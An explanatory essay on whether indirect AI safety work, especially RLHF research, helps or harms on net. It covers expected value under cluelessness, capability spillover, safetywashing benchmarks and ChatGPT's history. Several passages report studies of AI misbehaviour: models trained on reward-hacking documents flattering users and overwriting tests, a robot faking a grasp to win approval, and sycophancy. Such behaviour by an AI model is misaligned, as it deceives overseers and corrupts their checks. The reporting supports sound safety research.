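# Complex cluelessness about the indirect effects of AI safety work

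## Indirect safety work and the question of its sign

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many people in the field worry above all about an AI catastrophe, in which AI systems, or people who command them, kill much of humanity or take lasting control of its future. Some of their work is direct, as when a team finds and repairs a fault in a particular system. Much of the rest is indirect. Researchers publish methods in the hope that other developers will use them, founders start organisations, and prominent scientists warn the public. Any good this indirect work does comes through the later choices of other people, such as investors, imitators and legislators.

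Those people may choose badly. A method that makes a model better behaved may also make it easier to sell, and the revenue can pay for a stronger model. So people in the field argue about the sign of indirect work, meaning whether its total effect is good or bad.

Researchers still have reasons to work indirectly. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, draw on the study of accidents in other hazardous industries, where modern analysts look at the many factors that contribute to a failure instead of seeking a single root cause. A researcher can then reduce risk without fixing any particular failure, for instance by making a safety feature cheaper so that later designers include it more often. Early work may also matter more than late work. The paper cites a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which estimates that about 75% of safety-critical decisions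 are made early in a system's development. That report dealt with aircraft, and applying its figure to AI is a guess. The paper also lists competition as a contributing factor, because it leads teams to cut corners and ignore troubling signs. A project that improves one factor can make another worse.

### A method, a company and a warning

Suppose a safety researcher finds a better way to do reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. If other companies adopt it, their models will follow instructions and refuse harmful requests more reliably. But Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that training on users' preferences in summarising, answering questions and writing code can amount to making the model more intelligent in general, because users prefer smarter models. This is capability spillover, the part of a safety effort's effect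 that makes AI systems more capable or more profitable. Spillover need not be harmful, and Hendrycks and Mazeika say that greater capability can help safety as well as hurt it.

Spillover is only one way a training method can backfire. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI developer Anthropic, described several others in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. A promising technique may draw people away from a different approach that would have worked. It may work tolerably and persuade everyone that the problem is closer to being solved than it is. It may succeed and give a would-be dictator an AI that reliably obeys. Training may also hide warning signs, the small failures that alarm people in time. A forum post, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*,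 treats these signs as worth preserving and looks for kinds of technical research that keep as many of them visible as possible while giving up as little safety as possible.

The second example is an AI company founded by people who fear AI. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports Karnofsky's view that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a competitive frontier company, one whose models are among the most capable. Such a company can find safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. Karnofsky compares this to the campaign for cage-free eggs, in which animal advocates found it far easier to win pledges from grocers and fast-food chains than to change the law. The obvious drawback is that a new competitor brings more talent and money to building stronger models, and its rivals may respond by racing, which means speeding up or cutting safeguards for fear that others will get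 ahead. Karnofsky acknowledges that he has a stake in this dispute because he is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder.

Public warnings have worked through a longer chain of events. In 2023 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton publicly expressed alarm, the heads of the top AI companies signed a letter with them on the risk of extinction, and the British government held an international summit. Such warnings can help make regulation possible and provide sensible proposals for politicians to use in a crisis. They can also harden opponents, or convince investors and governments that the technology is powerful enough to be worth getting first. Karnofsky recalls 2023 as a hopeful year and says that quite moderate attempts to regulate AI have since met "incredible hostility". He does not claim that the warnings caused the hostility, and the order of events does not show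 that they did, since companies might have fought the same bills even if no scientist had warned of extinction.

### An average, and whether there is one

The claim that such work does more good than harm "in expectation" is about a weighted average. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For one-off choices, the probabilities are credences, or degrees of belief. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls one act subjectively better than another if its consequences have the higher expected value by the credences the agent holds when deciding. She distinguishes this from objective betterness, which depends on how things actually turn out. An agent who goes by expected value does not need to foresee how things will turn out over centuries, which nobody can do.

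Suppose a project will either succeed, with a value of +10, or backfire, with a value of −10, in arbitrary units. If the chance of success is p, the expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. At a 51% chance of success, this is 5.1 − 4.9 = +0.2.

Karnofsky's interviewer recalled that ten years earlier people in their circle often spoke of a "51/49" ratio of help to harm, and asked whether things had become clearer since. Karnofsky thought they had, though not by much, and that the odds are even closer to 50/50 for anyone who hopes to improve the very long run.

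The outcome in the 51% case is very uncertain, since success and failure lie 20 points apart, a hundred times the average. The average is still positive, so someone who wants the highest expected value should go ahead. A person can therefore be very unsure whether a project will help and still reach a clear verdict on it.

If the chance of success is exactly 50%, the expected value is zero. The expected value can also be at or near zero because nobody takes up the work, so it changes nothing. Karnofsky's interviewer thinks this is the most likely outcome for almost all safety work. In both cases, the person deciding knows the expected value and that it is too small to matter.

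Sometimes, though, the evidence does not support any one probability. Suppose the most anyone can justify is a range from 45% to 55%. The expected value is 4.5 − 5.5 = −1 at the lower end and 5.5 − 4.5 = +1 at the upper end, so the project's expected value has no single sign across the range.

Greaves denies that any plausible principle requires a credence of 50% whenever the arguments for and against a claim are inconclusive. That credence is natural for a coin about which one knows nothing, since every reason to expect heads is matched by a similar reason to expect tails. The case for a training method might rest on what researchers learn from it and the case against on what investors do next, and those considerations do not come in matching pairs. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases in which there are systematic reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. She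 allows that a sceptic may be right that a rational person must settle on some exact credence. If so, the range reflected only hesitation, and one of the plain averages above applies after all.

We can distinguish an average of zero from an average that does not exist by adding a small, certain benefit to the project, such as +0.5 for the training a junior researcher gets from it, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

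| State of belief | Chance of success | Expected value | With a certain +0.5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large uncertainty, positive average | 51% | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Average of zero | 50% | 0 | +0.5 |
| No determinate average | 45% to 55% | −1 to +1 | −0.5 to +1.5 |

The half point decides the matter if the average is zero, but not if there is no determinate average, because the range still runs from negative to positive. People who say "it's a wash, so I'll do the project I enjoy" have assumed that the average is zero, often without noticing.

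The distinction also matters when moving from a single project to the whole field. Karnofsky's interviewer suggested that doubling every kind of safety work at once must be better than a 51/49 bet, and Karnofsky agreed because noise falls as the sample grows. This is correct for independent copies of the 51% project. A thousand copies have about a 73% chance of a positive total, and ten thousand have about 98%. But if the projects share a flaw, they fail together and numbers give little protection. For example, they might all hasten stronger models, and haste might turn out to be what does the damage. Pooling also doesn't help when the only justified belief is 45% to 55% and the true figure is much the same for every project. Ten thousand projects would almost certainly do good overall if that figure is 55% and harm if it is 45%, so the sign of the total remains unknown.

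### What would have happened anyway

All of these sums first need values for the +10 and the −10. Those values should measure the counterfactual effect of a piece of work, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The usual mistake is to count everything that followed from the work. If others would have done the same work a month later, its effect is to give the world the result a month sooner, along with a month's worth of whatever good and harm the result does.

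Suppose a new method does 12 points of good a year by making models safer and 9 points of harm a year through spillover. Over ten years, that looks like a net gain of 30 points. But if a rival group was a month behind with the same method, the net gain is only one month's share, which is 1 point of good minus 0.75 points of harm, or 0.25 points.

In that case the effect gets smaller but keeps its sign. The sign can change if the useful half of the method and the safety half would have been discovered at different times. Companies have a strong incentive to find what sells, so suppose they would have reached the useful half within a month, while nobody else would have built the safety half for a year. Then the work did 12 points of good and 0.75 of harm. If the delays were reversed, it did 1 point of good and 9 of harm. The method is the same in both cases, and an observer who looked only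 at what followed its release could not tell them apart.

RLHF is one case where this is disputed. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post by Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, one commenter argued that either others would have developed RLHF anyway, so the safety researchers' work made no difference, or they would not have, so the work did harm through its spillover. The reply was that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits before calling the total negative. The reply seems right on both counts, but it leaves open how much sooner. The answers in that discussion were guesses in weeks, and one participant thought that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. A few weeks might still matter a great deal if something irreversible,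 such as the start of a race, happened in them.

Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic is also a counterfactual claim. He says that if the company dropped out, its competitors would be delighted and would recruit more easily. Even if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, he would expect AI development to slow only slightly, because others who want to win would take up the capital and much of the talent. Critics who think all developers would gladly slow down if the others did expect one company's restraint to have a bigger effect. The disagreement is about what particular executives and investors would do, which has not been tested.

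### Two questions, and the evidence for each

"Net impact" combines two questions. The first is how good or bad the traceable effects are, such as a change in a model's behaviour, the investment that followed a product, or a bill that passed or failed. The second is whether those effects settle the sign of the total, which also includes everything that follows later and elsewhere. Suppose a project's traced effects add up to +0.5. If the untraced effects average zero, the project is worth doing. If their average can only be narrowed to between −1 and +1, the sign of the total is undetermined, however carefully researchers measured the traced effects.

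Experiments can measure a single link in the chain well. A laboratory can train a model with and without a safety method and compare both its safety and its general skill, as Hendrycks and Mazeika ask every safety researcher to do. Such experiments leave out the reactions of investors and rival firms. Case histories include these reactions and can show that a safety project led to a product or a new competitor, but what would have happened without the project remains a matter of judgement. Formal models of races use hypothetical developers who choose how fast to go and how careful to be, and derive the conditions under which safer technology would lead them to take more risk. Whether real companies meet those conditions is an empirical question.

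Practitioners' estimates and cost-effectiveness models express effects from all the channels in one unit, which is needed to add them up, but their inputs are largely opinion. Philosophical arguments bear on the effects that remain untraced. They cannot show whether RLHF sped anything up, but they can be used to test the inference that these effects average out because nobody can trace them. Most claims of positive expected value rely on that inference.

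## What experiments show about safety methods that also make AI more useful

People in the field dispute the spillover of RLHF more than that of any other safety method. Experiments can settle part of the dispute.

### How RLHF works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. This gives the model a lot of knowledge, but the model does not reliably do what a user wants. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, OpenAI's GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments, which is how a web page of such assignments might continue. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions more reliably. InstructGPT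 responded to the same request by beginning the story.

About 40 contractors did the human part of the work. They wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had made up themselves, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those demonstrations. This is supervised fine-tuning. The tuned model then produced between four and nine answers to each of a larger set of prompts, and the contractors ranked them. From the rankings the team trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a contractor would prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the gap between two scores fixes the predicted preference:

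P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance for either answer. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the tuned model answers about 31,000 unlabelled prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the tuned model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model only approximates the contractors' judgments, so optimising too hard for its score can produce answers that score well but read badly. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the model departs from its supervised version. The team can then collect new rankings of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

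RLHF appeals to safety researchers because people can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write the better one. Ouyang and colleagues call it an important building block in several proposals for aligning systems more capable than people. But they told their contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The resulting model, InstructGPT, mostly followed instructions even when that could cause harm, and it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when explicitly asked to.

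### What it added over the alternatives

On prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points). That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They also preferred a small InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

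The spillover from RLHF is best judged against supervised fine-tuning, which a company would still have had without RLHF, rather than against raw GPT-3. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons with the supervised model. Ouyang and colleagues report that supervised tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and RLHF took 60, while GPT-3's pretraining had taken 3,640. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations a second. So a stage that used under 2% as much computation as pretraining, plus the contractors' paid work, made a clear difference to users. The comparison somewhat favours RLHF, because the RLHF model was trained on the rankings as well as the same demonstrations. Spending the same human effort on more demonstrations might have narrowed the gap.

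The safety gains were uneven. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of tasks where the answer should have come from the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but no fewer without that request, and it did no better on tests of social bias. The model with supervised tuning alone was the least toxic, but raters liked its answers least. The paper suggests that many of those answers may have been very short or degenerate.

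Reinforcement learning also lowered the model's scores on several standard academic tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax, and they removed most of it by mixing pretraining text back into the training. A laboratory that checked only those tests would have concluded that RLHF had no capability spillover, or even negative spillover, although the model had become far more useful on customers' prompts. Spillover includes profit as well as skill, so academic scores can miss the part that matters most to investors.

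A rougher comparison is between two OpenAI models. According to OpenAI's model index, text-davinci-002 was trained with supervised fine-tuning, apparently on the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, while text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT in November 2022, was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Some people who compared the two saw a modest improvement. Others had found 002 unimpressive in conversation and immediately thought ChatGPT was better. These reactions can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI generally used the best data it had at the time for each model, so 003 may also have had better data. And if 002 was trained on highly rated outputs, it already used human feedback, only without a reward model.

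*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence that RLHF was dispensable. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on just 1,000 examples, of which 750 came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and 250 were written or edited by hand. They used no reinforcement learning and no model of human preferences. On 300 prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases, Google's Bard's in 58% and GPT-4's in 43%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model learns almost everything in pretraining and that later tuning mainly teaches it which style to use with people, which they call the superficial alignment hypothesis.

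The 65% figure is weaker support than it looks. It counts ties in LIMA's favour, and it compares two systems built on different pretrained models, so the effect of the tuning can't be isolated. LIMA was also trained on only 13 examples of how to handle dangerous requests and gave safe answers to only 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent, which a company would have had to fix before selling it. On the other hand, adding 30 hand-written conversations to the training set greatly improved LIMA's ability to keep up a dialogue, which suggests that a chat product needed little beyond good examples. But the study appeared half a year after ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that developers would have found this method in 2022.

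Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023, seems to point the other way. It became hostile to some users, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it with supervised methods on chat transcripts, without RLHF. If they were right, the next best technique produced a chatbot that was much harder to sell. But this was a single hurried product, and its hostility could also have come from the underlying model or the instructions Microsoft gave it.

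The claim that a similar product was available without RLHF is about half right, because a useful assistant was probably possible but would probably have been worse. Of the comparisons here, only OpenAI's used the same pretrained model for both versions, and its raters chose the RLHF version nearly three times in four. Training experiments can't show whether a somewhat worse chatbot would have drawn the same investment.

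### Reinforcement learning without human raters

Developers later made large gains with a kind of reinforcement learning that needs no human ratings. The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, and a program checks the final answer or runs the code. In its January 2025 report on the model DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described applying this method to a pretrained model that had received no supervised fine-tuning. The model's success rate on the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from about 16% to more than 70% during training.

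Researchers dispute how much of this gain is new ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after such training by letting them attempt each problem many times. The trained model did better on a single attempt, but the untrained model caught up and often solved more problems when given dozens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues interpret this to mean that the training mostly makes the model more likely to succeed on its first try at problems it could already solve with more attempts. That partly fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, though success on the first try matters a good deal to customers.

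These results weaken part of the case for RLHF's spillover. Safety researchers brought human ratings to language models, and this newer source of capability doesn't use them. It does, like RLHF, run reinforcement learning on a large language model, and DeepSeek's algorithm is a variant of the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT. InstructGPT may have led to the later method sooner by showing that such training works at scale. It is just as possible that researchers who had spent years on reinforcement learning for games would have developed the method at the same time anyway.

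### Judging research by its spillover

Before ChatGPT existed, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a way for researchers to judge such work in advance. A researcher measures how much a new method improves a safety measure, such as how well a model detects unusual inputs, and how much it changes correlates of general capability, such as accuracy at classifying images. A method that improves safety and leaves capability alone is clearly differential progress, meaning that it makes models safer than they would have become by default. A method that raises both has a mixed effect, and Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that cautious researchers avoid it.

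One example is anomaly detection, the recognition of inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers are better at this, so a researcher could claim a safety gain just by building a more accurate one. Experiments show that some methods improve detection without much change in accuracy.

They also answer the objection that some safety problems can only be studied with more capable systems. They argue that many neglected problems don't require such systems, and that safety researchers can wait for others to advance general capabilities because the whole industry is already working on them.

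The proposal is a good discipline for laboratories, but it can't settle whether a method does more good than harm. Suppose a method raises safety by S units and capability by C units, each unit of safety is worth a, and each unit of capability adds b in danger. The net effect is aS − bC, which is positive only if S/C is greater than b/a. An experiment can measure S and C, but b/a depends on what companies and governments later do with stronger models, and b might even be negative if greater capability turns out to help safety. When C is zero, the bC term drops out and the proposal does give an answer, which is why the proposal is to aim for zero. But C has to include commercial usefulness, which InstructGPT's falling test scores did not reflect.

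### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, asked in *Safetywashing* (2024) whether the usual measures of safety are distinct from capability. They scored 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, including reasoning, mathematics and medical knowledge. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they called a model's position on it its capabilities score. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. A correlation of +1 means the models come in the same order on both, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

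For scale, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the team treated anything below 0.4 as low.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded to match human preferences | 0.79 |
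| Discrim-Eval | Group differences in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with general capability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and report its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing. MT-Bench is the most relevant of these benchmarks to the argument about RLHF, because it measures roughly what RLHF trains for. Its correlation with capability makes alignment with human preferences hard to distinguish from general capability across models. However, more capable models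 were also more sycophantic and had more dangerous knowledge, so greater capability does not improve every kind of safety.

Ren and colleagues give an example of a good measure that can mislead when people use it to compare different models. The Brier score penalises a model for stating confidence that doesn't match the facts. It is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term that depends on accuracy. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always says it is 95% sure, and another is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration error is zero. But the accuracy term is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the first and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model looks far better calibrated. For language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at about 0.96, while the calibration error alone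 correlated at 0.20. The Brier score does isolate calibration if researchers compare two methods on the same model and accuracy doesn't change. Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule to hold the model constant would last, because earlier research on robustness adopted such controls and later papers dropped them.

### What a correlation across models leaves open

These correlations describe finished models, so they don't show what any particular piece of research did. A team could improve a model's TruthfulQA score by teaching it to admit ignorance, without changing its other abilities. That work would have no spillover, even though TruthfulQA would still correlate with capability at about 0.8 across the industry. Conversely, resistance to jailbreaks correlates weakly and negatively with capability, but a bank might need a better defence against them before it buys a chatbot.

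Newer models tend to be larger and to have had more safety training, so size and safety training can rise together even if neither affects the other. If a safety property improves with scale anyway, work on it may be redundant and so have little benefit, but a high correlation doesn't show that the work speeds up AI development.

Later studies support the general worry but cast doubt on the exact numbers. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same concept rank models similarly. Capability tests did, but safety tests often didn't. Tests for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, and for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The accuracy score of BBQ, a widely reported test of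 social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. BBQ's questions ask, for example, which of two people is strong when the text gives no clue, and a model that reasons badly can fail them without being prejudiced. Grading by another language model also predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did.

In the same data, there was a strong tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and not refusing harmless ones, so a model could rise in one ranking at the expense of the other. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used a different method and found a compatible result. Across 134 models, a single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation in eight safety benchmarks, and the statistics favoured three abilities, which together explained 77%. The correlation between "safety" and capability therefore depends heavily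 on which kind of safety is measured.

The correlations also depend on which models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited tests of AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. In an early look at seven models, judging risks well and declining harmful tasks had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the team repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between general knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios went from −0.44 among 21 models to −0.16 among 40, though that change may be noise. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, so their moderate correlations deserve similar caution, but their strongest ones are less likely to disappear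 with a different set of models.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar scores on knowledge tests differed in safety depending on which company made them, and that within a single company the relation between capability and safety averaged near zero. This fits the idea that developers' choices affect safety apart from scale, but it is not a causal estimate, since each company supplied only a few models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone models are to unsafe conduct, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of chatbots by human preference. Scores on tests of what a model knows seem to track capability more closely than scores on tests of how it behaves. Ren and colleagues noticed the same pattern among their ethics benchmarks and warned against relying on it without measuring each case.

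### Spillover from evaluations and interpretability

Safety researchers also build tests and study how models work inside, and either activity can help people who want stronger models. One of the few documented cases is GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its creators meant it for experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on matters the supervisor does not fully understand. Ren and colleagues found that it correlated with capability at 0.78 and classed it as a capability benchmark, and by 2026 Wang and colleagues were using it as part of their measure of general knowledge. Ren and colleagues note that a benchmark acts as an implicit competition, so this safety project gave developers of stronger models another benchmark to compete on. They already had many others, and no one has measured how much GPQA added.

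In one documented case, researchers improved a model's design by borrowing from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers at Anthropic had described induction heads, small mechanisms in language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. In late 2022, Fu, Dao and colleagues published *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, a paper on state space models, which promised to handle long texts with less computation than transformers, the standard design. They used an artificial task based on induction heads to find out why state space models performed worse than transformers, then built a new component that could do the task. An explanation of how existing models work thus helped improve a different kind of model. However, the new component did not displace transformers, and the researchers might have found the weakness with another test.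 The correlational studies don't cover interpretability, because Ren and colleagues left it out for lack of established benchmarks.

### Text about misaligned AI

Safety researchers also publish a great deal, and developers train models on much of it. Some people fear that descriptions of AI systems deceiving their makers could teach models to do the same. In January 2025 Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested a narrow version of this in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The team generated documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. Some described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to it, and others said Claude did not do it. Models trained further on the first kind became more inclined to flatter users and to reason about maximising their reward,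 and a few tried to overwrite the tests that checked their code. Ordinary follow-up training removed the worst of this behaviour, but subtler effects remained.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on datasets with different amounts and kinds of text about AI. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about AI behaving well cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not erase them.

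Both studies used models much smaller than today's largest and exposed them to more of the relevant text, through synthetic documents, than ordinary web text would. They therefore show that the mechanism exists but provide little evidence about how much the published safety literature contributes to it. The same results indicate that developers can counter the effect by filtering out such text or outweighing it with text of the opposite kind, so the harm that a paper about deceptive AI does through this channel depends on whether they do so.

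## Human feedback training, ChatGPT and the dispute over how much it sped AI up

The dispute over RLHF concerns one chain of events, from a safety researcher's proposal in 2015 to ChatGPT in November 2022 and the spending that followed. It is mostly about what investors and rival companies did.

### The safety case for human feedback

Paul Christiano published his first post on the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train it towards the actions they rated highly. He did not expect a simple version to be enough, because people can't always judge consequences and an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to act before anyone can correct it. Most machine-learning researchers he spoke to never got as far as these deeper problems,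 because they thought human judgments cost too much to train on.

Christiano's early essay *Efficient feedback*, published on Arbital, addressed the cost of human feedback. His example was a system that answers questions in ordinary language. If developers train it on a database of human answers, it gets no credit for a good answer that differs from the recorded one, and it learns to imitate people even where it could do better or should admit ignorance. People could score the system's own answers instead, but they would have to keep scoring as the system changed. Christiano proposed training a second system to predict the scores, as the reward model does in RLHF today. He was motivated by safety, since he thought methods with more human involvement were generally preferable for keeping control of AI, and their cost was already stopping researchers from trying them.

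The example is close to ChatGPT, and the essay even considers whole conversations in which users ask for clarification or complain about errors, so the commercial use was visible early. The safety plan also depended on the method being useful. In his slides *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) proposed that for whatever kind of AI works, researchers should build an aligned version that is nearly as efficient, because developers would otherwise have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment. A method that meets this standard makes aligned AI easier to sell, so the plan involved some capability spillover from the start.

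Christiano meant human judgment to be a first step. Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI Growth*, an account of his work for general readers, illustrates its limits with chess, where a person who has not mastered the game may criticise a computer's move and later realise that the computer was right. Christiano hoped to move on to techniques in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone.

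OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team published the first large demonstration of human feedback training in June 2017. Christiano had thought of simulating the feedback with a program, but his manager Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), opens with the safety concern that people who write an AI's goal by hand may get it slightly wrong, which can be dangerous. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one closer to the goal. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, made in less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand and got a clumsier flip.

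The announcement reported the developers' success, but also that training for approval can reward deceptive appearances. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team fixed this by adding lines that made depth easier to see.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and his co-authors at DeepMind expanded the idea into a wider programme, which they presented as a way to build AI agents that act on their users' intentions.

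### From video games to a chatbot

Christiano wanted to use language models from the beginning. In mid-2017 he and OpenAI's Alec Radford built a prototype with an older type of language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. The team he started in 2018 finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. After a follow-up project, the method seemed ready for production. Some of the team, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, began applying it to OpenAI's products, work that led to InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, and Leike, by then at OpenAI, took over the team.

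The history doesn't fit well with some critics' claim that the RLHF researchers are responsible for OpenAI's whole turn towards language models. Google researchers introduced the transformer, and Christiano says Radford's work on pretraining had no relationship to alignment. But he also says the strongest case that safety researchers did harm rests on their part in training language models in general, and that RLHF matters less. Judging RLHF alone would therefore leave out the contribution he finds most troubling.

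John Schulman led the team that made ChatGPT. In the May 2024 interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the product grew out of WebGPT, which answered questions using a web browser. People who ask questions want to ask follow-up questions, so a conversational version was the obvious next step. His team built it on GPT-3.5, which was stronger than GPT-3 and finished training at the beginning of 2022. GPT-4 finished training that August, and Schulman recalled that people at OpenAI then forgot about chat for a while. When they returned to it, they mixed the chat data with the instruction-following data. Contractors found chat easier to grade, because most people have some idea of how a helpful robot should behave.

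OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January and could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster.

### Christiano's defence

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. Christiano's main argument for the benefits of RLHF was that researchers can't work productively on harder alignment problems until they have implemented basic solutions. He thought few researchers would be persuaded by warnings of a subtle failure in RLHF if nobody had built it or seen it fail. Debate and similar proposals need the same machinery, especially a reward learned from an expensive human judge. He also thought that an alignment field that avoided anything useful to companies would have little engineering experience when it needed it.

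Other safety researchers also argued that the likely alternative was to train AI on automatic rewards, such as for winning games or proving theorems, and hope that it would turn out helpful. They wanted to move the culture of AI companies towards human feedback. This worked only in part, since developers later made large gains with automatic rewards.

Among the objections Christiano then answered was that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so brings dangerous systems closer. He replied that RLHF was not very important to revenue at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that as it became more important, more people would have developed it anyway. He expected safety research to speed AI up only slightly in general, because safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed it up. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by making it worse at doing what people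 want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

His argument about profits came at an awkward time, when a product trained with RLHF was breaking records. The comparisons available since then partly support him on quality, but raters strongly preferred InstructGPT to the supervised version, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly as well".

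Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, meaning abilities that AI already has but that people have not noticed or used. Without RLHF, he argued, people would underestimate AI for longer, so progress would be slower for a time and then faster and more abrupt when they realised their mistake. Spending would follow the same pattern, since a company that starts from a lower level has more room to increase it quickly. He would rather powerful AI arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion. This is because he believes most effective safety work will happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous kind, so the speed of progress in that final period matters most. He thought that, in expectation, these effects cancel most of the benefit of going slower.

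Another objection is that RLHF hides problems by training away bad behaviour that people can see while leaving bad behaviour that looks fine. Christiano pointed out that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with a deliberately weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results, which makes realistic failures easier to produce. This answers the objection for people inside AI companies, but less so for politicians and the public, who mostly see the finished product. They learned more about how a model can misbehave from Microsoft's hostile Bing chatbot than they would have from a well-tuned one.

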